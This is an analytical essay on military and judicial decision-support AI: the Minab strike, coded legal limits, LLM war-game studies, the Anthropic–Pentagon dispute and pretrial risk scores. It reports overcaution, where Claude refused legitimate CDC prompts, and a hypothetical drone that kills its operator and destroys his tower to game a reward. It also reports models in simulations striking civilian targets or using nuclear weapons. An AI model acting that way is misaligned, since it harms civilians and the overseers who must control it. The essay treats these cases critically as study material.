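Automation bias usually means accepting a machine's answer too readily, but these staff seem to have trusted the machine to perform a check that Palantir says it never agreed to provide. A reviewer who believes the software has already checked for outdated records has less reason to look for them herself, and a clean-looking file seems to confirm that there are none.

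The officials are anonymous, and people in the chain of command may have an interest in blaming a contractor's software, while the contractor has an interest in blaming the data. Still, the two accounts are compatible. People created the false record and failed to correct it, and the software let them prepare targets without reading each record closely. The published evidence does not show whether anyone would have used extra time to check the records, so it is unclear how much the speed mattered.

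### What officials and UN investigators found

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found no evidence that the school was used for military purposes. The mission judged the failure to verify the target to be reckless rather than negligent, because the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building.

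*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) says the mission concluded that the US had targeted the school building intentionally, and rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit it by accident. But attackers can target a building intentionally without knowing that it is a school. The finding of recklessness concerns what the attackers should have done about their uncertainty over what the building was.

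The mission also says that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's sources instead stress the building's old classification. Both could have contributed, but they need different remedies, because updating a database does not help verify a new report of a commander's location.

The Pentagon has held back its own findings. President Trump said in July that he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, although people involved said the investigation had been almost complete for months. The investigation reportedly found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike.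 Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would try to force the report's release.

### A list of protected sites has to be current

Software can apply even a constraint as clear as "never strike a school" only to sites that its database records as schools. At Minab, the database falsely recorded the school as a high-priority naval facility, so the constraint would have permitted the attack. Ranking then made the error worse, because a good ranking puts that sort of target near the top.

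The age of the records matters as much as the wording of the rule. If one military site in 1,000 becomes a school, a clinic or housing each year, and nobody checks the records for seven years, about 7 in every 1,000 targets will be civilian. If staff check every record once a year, at most about 1 in 1,000 will be.

The pace of the campaign determines how many of these errors cause harm before anyone can react. At 100 targets a week, commanders using the seven-year-old list would attack a civilian site about once every ten days. They could stop after the first such attack and review the remaining targets. At 1,000 targets on the first day, they would hit all seven civilian sites before anyone had investigated any of the attacks.

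Checking at that pace is feasible. An hour for each of 1,000 targets is 1,000 hours of work, or five ten-hour days for 20 analysts. On Sankar's figures, this would take less than 2% of the time Maven saves. Analysts could also do most of the checking in advance, since the base at Minab had been on file for years. An hour may not be enough for every site, but an analyst could find a school's website in that time.

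Requiring a recent check before every strike would be more useful than a longer list. A missing or old entry would then block the strike, whereas at Minab it allowed one. The rule would delay attacks on real bases, and planners would complain, but they could reduce the delay by keeping the records up to date.

### The case that AI can spare civilians

Supporters of military AI point to the mistakes that people make without it. Manson says that Maven's backers hoped it would protect civilians as well as troops, and that one person involved noted that the United States regularly makes mistakes in war. In August 2021, for example, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. Margulies, in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (2023), cites the Air Force's finding that contributing factors included a lack of high-resolution video and confirmation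 bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

Margulies, a law professor, thinks AI could give planners more information about when civilians are usually at a site and flag those who appear unexpectedly. A model might alert an analyst to a child in a courtyard when the analyst is already convinced he is watching a terrorist's house.

He also argues that states have a legal duty to make such improvements. The law of war requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and he reads this as covering an army's technology, training and institutions as well as individual attacks. His reason is that a commander can reasonably rely on the intelligence available to him and cannot recheck every file. If a file is wrong, people may die from a preventable mistake even though the commander has not broken the law, so someone further up has to be responsible for the quality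 of the files.

Minab fits this argument well. Albergotti points out that the information was public, and that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Some targeting experts want software to automatically compare target records with services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. Palantir's new function rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies, but that doesn't show how many it misses.

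Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, says he wanted such help partly because by 2017 he could barely find people to work in targeting, which he calls a moribund career field. He also says a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and he warns against relying so heavily on machine outputs that human review suffers.

Software that looks for reasons not to strike has a great advantage over software that looks for targets, because its false alarms take up analysts' time and may delay a strike, while false alarms from a target-finding model may kill people. If a checking model reviewed the 1,000 targets, of which 7 are civilian, and caught 90% of the civilian sites while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, it would send analysts about 56 files, about 6 of them describing civilian sites. Analysts could spend ten hours on each of the 56 files in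 560 hours, little more than half the time needed to spend one hour on each of the 1,000 targets.

The checker would still miss some sites, and analysts might stop looking at the 944 files it passed. Minab was an easy case because the school had a website. If a village school had no online presence, the checker would find nothing on a map that conflicted with its file. An enemy who knew about the check could also list a barracks as a kindergarten.

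### What would test that case

Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, even though each accident attracts attention. The comparison depends on records of both miles driven and crashes. The public has neither a list of AI-assisted strikes nor a reliable count of the people killed in them.

The Pentagon could first test a checking tool outside of war. It could give the tool old target files as they stood before known mistakes, mixed with files on genuine bases, without telling the developers which were which. Analysts would review the same files with and without the tool. The results would show how many civilian sites each method caught, how many bases it wrongly flagged, and whether the tool made analysts less careful with the files it passed. The sample would need to include places with little information online.

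Testing the effect in the field is harder. Commands could introduce the tool on different dates while keeping their strike rules the same. The Somali comparison lacked these conditions. Commands would have to record which strikes used the tool, how many civilian deaths they expected, and how many people died according to a count independent of the attacking unit. Margulies suggests that armies also publish an assessment of how a policy will affect civilians, explain their choices and invite comments from outside organisations.

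The result should include total civilian deaths as well as deaths per strike. In Somalia, 153 strikes would have killed no more civilians than the previous 64 only if deaths per strike had fallen by about 58%. A tool that cut deaths per strike by 30% would be an improvement, but 153 strikes would still have killed about 42 civilians, compared with 25 in the previous 64.

Supporters could reply that faster targeting shortens wars or prevents them. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians. If so, a campaign with more strikes could kill fewer people overall. Testing that would require comparing whole wars, including deaths from ground fighting, and the United States has not published the data needed to do this for Iran or Somalia.

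## Writing limits into military software

A rule against striking schools works only if the records are accurate, as the strike at Minab showed. Armed forces still need such rules, and somebody has to decide where to put them. A developer can write a limit into code that checks each proposed attack. The company that makes a language model can train it to avoid certain choices, and users can add instructions in a prompt. A supplier can also forbid some uses in the contract without changing the software.

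### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2007 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed giving military robots an "ethical governor", named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The robot's planning software proposes an attack, and the governor checks it before the weapon can fire. The governor permits lethal force only if the attack breaks no prohibition and fulfills at least one obligation, such as an order to attack a certain kind of target. It also blocks the attack if the governor can't keep expected civilian harm within a limit that depends on the target's importance.

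One of Arkin's simulations recreated an incident from 2006, when American forces in Afghanistan saw a large group of Taliban at a funeral and held their fire. The simulated governor withheld permission to fire because the group was in a cemetery. It could do so only because the cemetery was marked on the software's map.

A thought experiment from 2023 shows why it matters that the governor forbids whatever nobody has authorised. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying air-defence sites. In the scenario, the drone killed its operator when he withheld permission to attack. Its trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communications tower he was using. News outlets reported this as a real simulation, but Hamilton later clarified that he had misspoken and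 that the Air Force had never run it.

The story is a fair illustration of a penalty that covers one harm but omits the next, though it is not evidence about any actual drone. Arkin's governor would block the attacks on the operator and his tower even if nobody had thought to prohibit them, because no obligation requires either attack.

### Turning the law of war into formulas

Fifteen years after Arkin's proposal, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers went further in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* and wrote some of the legal duties as formulas. They describe a weapon that takes over all of a commander's functions, though they note that a decision aid might need only the parts that sort targets and estimate harm. They have not built the weapon. They aim to show that someone could program the tests, and they make no claim about how feasible each part would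 be in practice.

The system would list the available attacks and predict the possible results of each, with probabilities. It would then score every result for military advantage and for incidental harm to civilians. The scores would come from a model that developers train on examples rated by people. The formulas use the expected values of those scores:

| Legal duty | Computed test | What the system needs to know |
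|---|---|---|
| Distinction | No formula | Whether the target is a military objective |
| Proportionality | Harm ÷ advantage is no more than a threshold, p | Expected harm, expected advantage and p |
| Minimising harm | Choose the option with the lowest harm ÷ advantage | Both values for every available option |
| Choosing between targets | If the advantage is about equal, choose the target with less harm | Both values for each target, and what counts as "about equal" |

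Kwik and his co-authors accept that telling combatants from civilians may still be very difficult for software, but they expect easier tasks, such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones, to become feasible soon. The formulas therefore depend on someone having already determined who is a combatant.

The proposal gives no value for p, and there is no obvious way to choose one. Suppose the system measures harm in expected deaths and the raters score advantage from 0 to 10. Then p is a number of deaths per point of advantage. If p is 1, an attack with 6 expected deaths and an advantage of 4 has a ratio of 1.5, so the system classifies it as illegal. If a different rater scores the advantage at 8, the ratio falls to 0.75 and the system classifies the attack as legal, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

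The law forbids "excessive" harm but gives no unit for comparing a dead civilian with a destroyed radar. Even measuring the harm alone requires a common scale for deaths, injuries and ruined homes. Using expected values is a further choice, because it counts a 10% chance of 50 deaths the same as 5 certain deaths.

Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that a human commander doesn't put either quantity into numbers, and that lawyers often call these judgements qualitative and subjective. They conclude that opaque neural networks may do the scoring, because the law sets no strict standard for it, as long as the legal tests that follow are transparent. But a test such as whether 6 divided by 8 is less than 1 is already easy to check. After a disputed strike, people would want to know why the target scored 8, and the scoring would be the hardest part of the system to explain.

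A ratio has one advantage over the flat limit of 20 civilian deaths that the Israeli army reportedly set in Gaza, because it allows less harm when the target matters less. With p at 2, the formula allows up to 20 deaths for a commander who scores 10 but only 2 for a junior fighter who scores 1. This protection depends on nobody inflating the junior fighter's score and on an accurate estimate of harm. With the Israeli army's phone-based estimates, the strike on the Malaka family's house could also have passed under this formula.

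The test for minimising harm can favour the option with more expected deaths, because it compares deaths relative to military advantage. Suppose one option has an advantage of 10 and 4 expected deaths, and another has an advantage of 6 and 3 expected deaths. The ratios of deaths to advantage are 0.4 and 0.5, so the system chooses the first option, which has one more expected death. That may be defensible, since the law lets commanders consider how much advantage they would lose by taking a precaution, but it involves a judgement about the value of a life that isn't apparent from the test's name.

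The tests can also conflict because, as written, each checks the full list of options, and an attack must pass them all. A harmless option has the lowest ratio even if it achieves too little to meet the commander's goal. It would then pass the test for minimising harm but fail the one for the goal, while every useful option would fail the test for minimising harm. The system would recommend nothing, even if a useful option were lawful. Removing options that miss the goal before comparing the rest for harm would fix this. The error favours civilians, but commanders might stop using software that blocked lawful attacks for no reason they could see.

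Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations*, describe more modest software that represents how damage from attacks on an enemy's AI systems might spread to civilians, for instance when a military system shares data infrastructure with hospitals. It records how long the effects might last, how far they might reach, and how severe and how likely they would be.

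Maathuis and Cools print two rules. The first flags a collateral damage risk when an attack would cause such damage and the target's data quality scores 0.5 or less. The second calls for measures to reduce harm when the probability of damage is at least 75% and its severity is "Severe". Neither rule includes military advantage, so neither can be used to determine whether the harm would be excessive. Maathuis and Cools therefore overstate what these two rules can do when they write that rules of this kind ensure proportionality checks. Having a person weigh the harm against the military advantage is closer to what the ICRC says the law requires. That person would still have to consider attacks the rules don't flag, since a 70% chance of severe harm would not trigger the second rule.

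### Language models in a simulated war

The limits on what a language model may recommend come mostly from its training and the instructions in its prompt. No formula specifies them completely, so researchers have to observe the model's choices to find out whether the limits hold.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three models that had no special military training: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. Newer models have since replaced all three. In each simulation, a single model played all six unnamed countries in an air war set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each country could choose up to three actions per turn for 14 turns. Fifteen of the 30 available actions were strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power facilities, and civilian targets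 such as hospitals and refugee camps.

| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The six countries made as many as 252 choices per simulation, and a sixth of the options were civilian targets, so a player choosing at random would have struck about 42 of them. All three models therefore avoided civilian targets most of the time. But distinction is an absolute rule, and even the best model broke it in one simulation out of six.

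The strikes also came in clusters. Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90 strikes per simulation, or 27 over 30 simulations, and all of them occurred in five simulations. LLaMA-3.1 made about 104 strikes in 20 simulations, also about five in each. The models thus differed mainly in how often a simulation included any strikes on civilian targets. A person who stopped each simulation at the first such strike might have prevented most of the others, provided they didn't all happen in the same turn.

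Drinkall also gave each dual-use and civilian target an expected number of civilian deaths, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area, based on three real attacks on similar places. The measure imitates American casualty cut-off values. Under one of these, strikes in Iraq in 2003 with 30 expected deaths reportedly needed approval from the most senior officials. The average number of expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a planning tool that behaves well in a single exchange may behave worse late in a long crisis. The war's location made little difference to the number of civilian targets struck.

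Drinkall cautions that filling half of the menu with strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that confirming the smaller differences would take more repetitions. Drinkall also notes that no human officers played the same scenarios, so the results don't show whether the models did worse than people would have.

The simulation also differs from real targeting because its menu identified the civilian targets. Models that struck a refugee camp had chosen an item labelled "refugee camp". A programmer could have prevented every civilian strike by deleting five items from the menu. At Minab, the menu would have listed the school as a naval facility. The simulation tests whether a model respects a limit when it can see that the limit applies. A model that fails this easier test shouldn't be proposing attacks, but passing it would not show that the model can recognise a school. Mavi and colleagues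 (2025), whom Drinkall cites, measured how often models refused openly unlawful targeting orders, and that kind of test has the same limitation.

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study of war games in which more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the 21 games, and no model chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when there was a deadline. A detail of the set-up that a user might think harmless, such as a deadline, can therefore change how much a model's training restrains it.

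These games show that newer models can still make extreme choices in a crisis, and that test results under one set of instructions are a poor guide to how a model will behave under another. They don't predict how often a deployed system would recommend a nuclear strike, because the models may have treated them as games, as human players sometimes do, and because no real command gives a chatbot that authority.

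### Anthropic's two contract terms

Training can also make a model refuse legitimate work. In 2025 a general commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The Pentagon also used Claude, including within Maven, but had a separate version for national security work. Anthropic's terms of use for that version prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

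The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The terms allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered that every AI contract include a clause permitting all lawful uses. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused.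 On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. The company said that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still do serious harm. Anthropic also regarded the limits as part of its founding purpose. A supplier knows its product's failures better than most customers do, and a manufacturer that sells equipment for a use it believes to be unsafe would bear some of the blame for the results. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

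The government argues that it, rather than a vendor, should decide how the military uses software. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that no vendor would hold a veto. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chooses a company's chief executive. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, adds that the armed forces cannot plan properly if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

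According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the two limits would have ruled out little that it wanted to do at the time. But the department would have lost the freedom to change its mind and to decide for itself whether a particular system counted as autonomous. Anthropic was concerned about that same freedom, since "all lawful uses" would also cover anything that became lawful later.

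### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., on 9 March, because Hegseth had relied on two different statutes. The two courts reached opposite results:

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose actions can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
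| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Failure to follow procedure beforehand | Violated Anthropic's right to due process | Harmless error |
| Result | Label struck down | Label upheld, 2–1 |

The difference in wording explains much of the disagreement between the two courts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the appeals court distinguished the California ruling without rejecting it. Their disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile, because both courts were considering the same events. The California court relied partly on the government's conduct. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security days before he called Anthropic a threat, and officials kept negotiating with the company afterwards.

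In Washington, the judges in the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, cites as evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would violate its terms. That assertion is hard to reconcile with Amodei's public statement that the company never objected to particular military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that this statute also required malicious intent.

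Training can make a model refuse an order in the middle of an operation, which a contract term cannot do. The majority held that Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her concern is fair, given how language models behave in war games, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models, so its remaining objection was distrust of the company.

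Neither side disputes that the Pentagon may buy its software elsewhere, and Thayer accepts that a company may turn down the government's business. The practical question is whether a company that refuses a term loses only its own contract or also its sales to other defence contractors. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports that Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

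Anthropic filed that request on 13 October. In *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, Foretek (2026) reports that the government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. The California ruling protects Anthropic from the label under the first statute, but the label under the second remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts and its contractors' work on them. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was about to finish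 moving its classified work to other models.

### Who the contract would have protected

Even if Anthropic wins, the two limits would cover few of the people in the military cases so far. The surveillance term protects Americans, so it would not stop anyone from scoring the population of a foreign city. The other term applies to autonomous warfare, but the software used in Gaza and before the Minab strike counts as decision support.

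A coded rule can block an attack, and a trained model can refuse to propose one. A contract gives the supplier a right to complain or withdraw, which is of little use if the supplier cannot see what the customer is doing. The people under surveillance or attack are not parties to the contract and usually could not enforce it. A contractual limit also ends when the customer changes supplier, as the Pentagon did.

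Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". If those terms bind the Pentagon, it has accepted limits from OpenAI close to those it punished another company for demanding. How close depends on the exact wording and on who decides whether a use breaks the terms. OpenAI also supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. A statute would meet the government's objection to a private veto, because elected representatives would set the limit, and it would apply to every supplier.

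## Pretrial release: arrest as a stand-in for crime

Statutes limit whom American courts may jail before trial. The details vary by state, but judges generally have to consider whether a defendant is likely to flee or would endanger anybody. The defendant hasn't yet been convicted, and the judge may know little about him. Many courts therefore use decision-support systems that score defendants, as US immigration authorities do with people they may detain.

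Two of the best-known tools are COMPAS, a commercial product, and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the foundation Arnold Ventures paid researchers to develop. The PSA uses nine factors covering age, charge and criminal history. It scores a person's risk of missing court and risk of new criminal activity, each from 1 to 6, and flags people with a raised risk of violence. A separate local framework turns these scores into a recommendation, such as release without cash bail, the deposit a defendant must otherwise pay to go free.

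### What the law asks and what courts record

The Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* and the University of New Mexico's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* (2025) both say that the PSA predicts whether a person will engage in new criminal activity. But in a trial of the PSA in Utah, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, count new arrests and citations for offences that can lead to incarceration. Advancing Pretrial, a project on pretrial assessment, more exactly says that such tools estimate whether people will appear in court and remain arrest-free.

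Police never learn of many crimes, and they sometimes arrest innocent people. The number of arrests also depends on where they patrol. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on these tools, warns that police resources can distort the recorded outcome. Suppose 30% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, and police catch 20% of these offenders in the first neighbourhood and 40% in the second. The rearrest rates are then 6% and 12%. A model that predicts rearrest accurately will rate people in the second neighbourhood as twice as risky, although they offend at the same rate. Checking its predictions against later arrests wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same police made those arrests. Predicting only violent crime probably reduces the distortion, since police are more likely to hear about a shooting than a drug sale.

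Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which depend less on policing. But a missed date is a poor proxy for flight. The Utah trial counts one whenever the court issues a warrant because a defendant missed a required appearance, so a defendant whose bus didn't come is recorded the same way as one who left the country. Suppose 20 of 100 defendants miss a date, and only 2 of them have fled. A perfect predictor of missed dates would flag all 20, and a court that jailed them to prevent flight would be wrong about 18. Some of those 18 might have needed only a text reminder or a ride. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, advise limiting use of the missed-appearance score there.

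### Nobody sees what detained people would have done

Courts learn how defendants behave after release only from those they release. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) calls this the selective labels problem. Suppose judges release 60 of 100 defendants who look identical on paper, and police rearrest 12 of the 60, or 20%. Nobody knows how the other 40 would have behaved. If judges jailed them because of threats that no database records, police might have rearrested half of them after release, and the true rate for all 100 would be 32%. If the judges were reacting to something unrelated to risk, such as a scowl, the rate might still be 20%, and the developer's records would be the same.

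Time in jail also makes people look safer than they are. A defendant who spends six months of a one-year study in jail has only six months in which police could arrest him for something new.

A judge deciding whether to require cash bail needs to know how bail would change a defendant's behaviour, so even a perfect forecast of behaviour after release is not enough. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into those who would not offend with or without bail, those who would offend either way, those who would offend only without bail, and those who would offend only with it. A high risk score doesn't show whether bail would stop someone from offending or whether they would offend regardless.

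*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) estimated that only about 5% of arrested people in Dane County, Wisconsin, would behave better because of bail. If that's right, a court would have no good reason to demand money from any of the other 95%, even if it could rank them perfectly by risk. Keeping someone in jail is different because it stops him from committing crimes outside while he is there.

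### Bail as optimisation under constraints

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, write the choice as an optimisation problem. Let Y be 1 if a defendant would commit a violent crime after release and 0 if he wouldn't. Let X be what the court knows about him, and let d(X) be 1 if it detains him and 0 if it releases him. The objective, which they call immediate utility, is

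u = E[Y·d(X)] − c·E[d(X)].

E means the average over all defendants. The first term is the benefit of preventing violent crimes, and the second is the harm of detention, where c is the harm of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes. If p is the probability that a defendant with characteristics X would commit a violent crime, the objective equals E[d(X)·(p − c)]. Detaining that defendant raises the objective only when p is greater than c. If c is 0.2, the court maximizes the objective by detaining everyone whose risk is above 20%. Among defendants just above that threshold, detaining five people prevents about one violent crime.

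The formula gives all violent crimes the same weight, and does the same for all detentions. Jailing a single man with savings counts the same as jailing a mother of three. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that the weights could vary mathematically, but that estimating them for each person is difficult.

Without a fairness constraint, the best rule applies the same risk threshold to everybody. The study considers three constraints meant to reduce racial disparities. Two of them, statistical parity and predictive equality, generally require a different threshold for each racial group. For example, the court might detain white defendants whose risk is at least 10%, but black defendants only if their risk is at least 20%. Under the third, conditional statistical parity, the thresholds also depend on a factor that policymakers consider legitimate, which in this study is the number of prior convictions.

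The researchers used data on 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, to estimate the downside of each constraint. They trained a model without using race to predict whether a defendant would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. Every rule had to detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS had classified as medium or high risk.

| Constraint | What must be equal across racial groups | Detainees who are low risk | Added violent crime |
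|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of defendants detained | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | Share detained among people with a similar number of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" defendants are those who would go free if the court considered only public safety. Each rule detains 300 out of 1,000 defendants. Under statistical parity, 51 of those detained are low risk, and 51 higher-risk defendants go free in their place. But the single threshold detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants with no later arrest for a violent crime, it detains 32% of those who are black and 14% of those who are white. Statistical parity closes the 22-point gap in overall detention rates but raises violent crime by 9%.

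The 9% is measured in arrests, however. If police are more likely to arrest a black defendant than a white one for the same assault, the model overstates the risk of releasing black defendants, and part of the 9% reflects a difference in policing. The sample also leaves out people who spent less than two years outside jail, unless police arrested them for a violent crime in that time. Fixing the detention rate at 30% leaves c implicit, equal to the risk of the lowest-risk defendant the court detains.

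### Why the fairness constraints conflict

Critics of COMPAS point out that among defendants who didn't reoffend, it labelled black people as risky more than twice as often as white people. Its defenders can answer that its scores are calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score reoffend at about the same rate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

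Both claims can be true at once. In this invented example, police later arrest 60% of people with a high score and 20% of people with a low score, whichever group they belong to:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high score | 50 | 20 |
| People with a low score | 50 | 80 |
| People with a later arrest | 40 | 28 |
| High scores among people with no later arrest | 20 of 60 | 8 of 72 |
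| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| Share wrongly flagged | 40% | 40% |

To reduce Group A's false positive rate to 11%, the court would have to release two thirds of its high scorers while still detaining every high scorer in Group B. The court would then be treating people with the same score differently because of their group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the conflict generally disappears only if the groups have the same base rate. Even then, if one group's risks are more spread out, more of its members may lie above a single threshold.

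Calibration alone is weak protection against a dishonest official. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In their example, 20% of each racial group reoffend. He uses prior arrests to sort black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but assigns every white defendant a risk of 20%. He then detains everyone whose score is above 30%. The scores are calibrated, yet he detains only black defendants.

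### Who bears each error

When a court jails someone who would have returned for trial and harmed nobody, most of the harm falls on the defendant. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang estimated that harm in *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (2018), using cases from Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County. Some bail judges there were stricter than others, and defendants were assigned to judges almost at random. This let the researchers compare similar defendants who were released and detained. Detention raised the chance of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mainly because more people pleaded guilty. It also lowered by about 9 percentage points the chance of having a formal job three to four years later.

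At a threshold of 20%, the court detains five people to prevent one violent crime. By these estimates, detaining those five also leads to about 0.7 additional convictions and the loss of nearly half a job. The estimates apply to people about whom judges disagree, roughly those near a threshold. Policymakers could include such effects in c, but only if someone estimates them first. The study also found no net effect on future crime, because detention prevented some crimes before trial but seems to have increased crime later, an effect that immediate utility does not count.

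When a parent is detained before trial, their children lose the parent's wages and care. *Public safety assessment*, an article on the tool, says that detention can destabilise families and is associated with longer terms of incarceration. None of the constraints in the Broward study protects children, because each compares only defendants.

When a court wrongly releases someone, the harm falls on the person he attacks, and often nobody can know at the hearing who that will be. A higher threshold for detention for one group may also endanger more people in the neighbourhoods where its members live, so a constraint meant to help a community can harm other people in it.

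Newspapers can report a wrongful release and name the judge. A wrongful detention produces no comparable evidence, because nobody can observe that the detained person would have committed no crime if released. Judges therefore have a reason to be too strict. Albright (2024) suggests in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a score might help with this. Lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 50% in marginal cases, perhaps because a judge could point to the recommendation if something went wrong. A judge could presumably also use a harsh recommendation to defend detaining someone.

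### The New York bail study

The best-known evidence that software could do better than judges comes from New York City. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) trained a machine-learning model on the city's past bail cases and simulated what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to release.

The researchers first had to account for what jailed defendants would have done if released. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, cases were assigned to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Defendants whom only lenient judges released therefore provide evidence about similar defendants whom strict judges jailed. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried different assumptions about how much information the judges had that the model lacked.

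In the simulation, the model cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. A city could achieve either reduction in full, but not both. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, so much of the 24.7% could be absences with ordinary causes, such as a missed bus.

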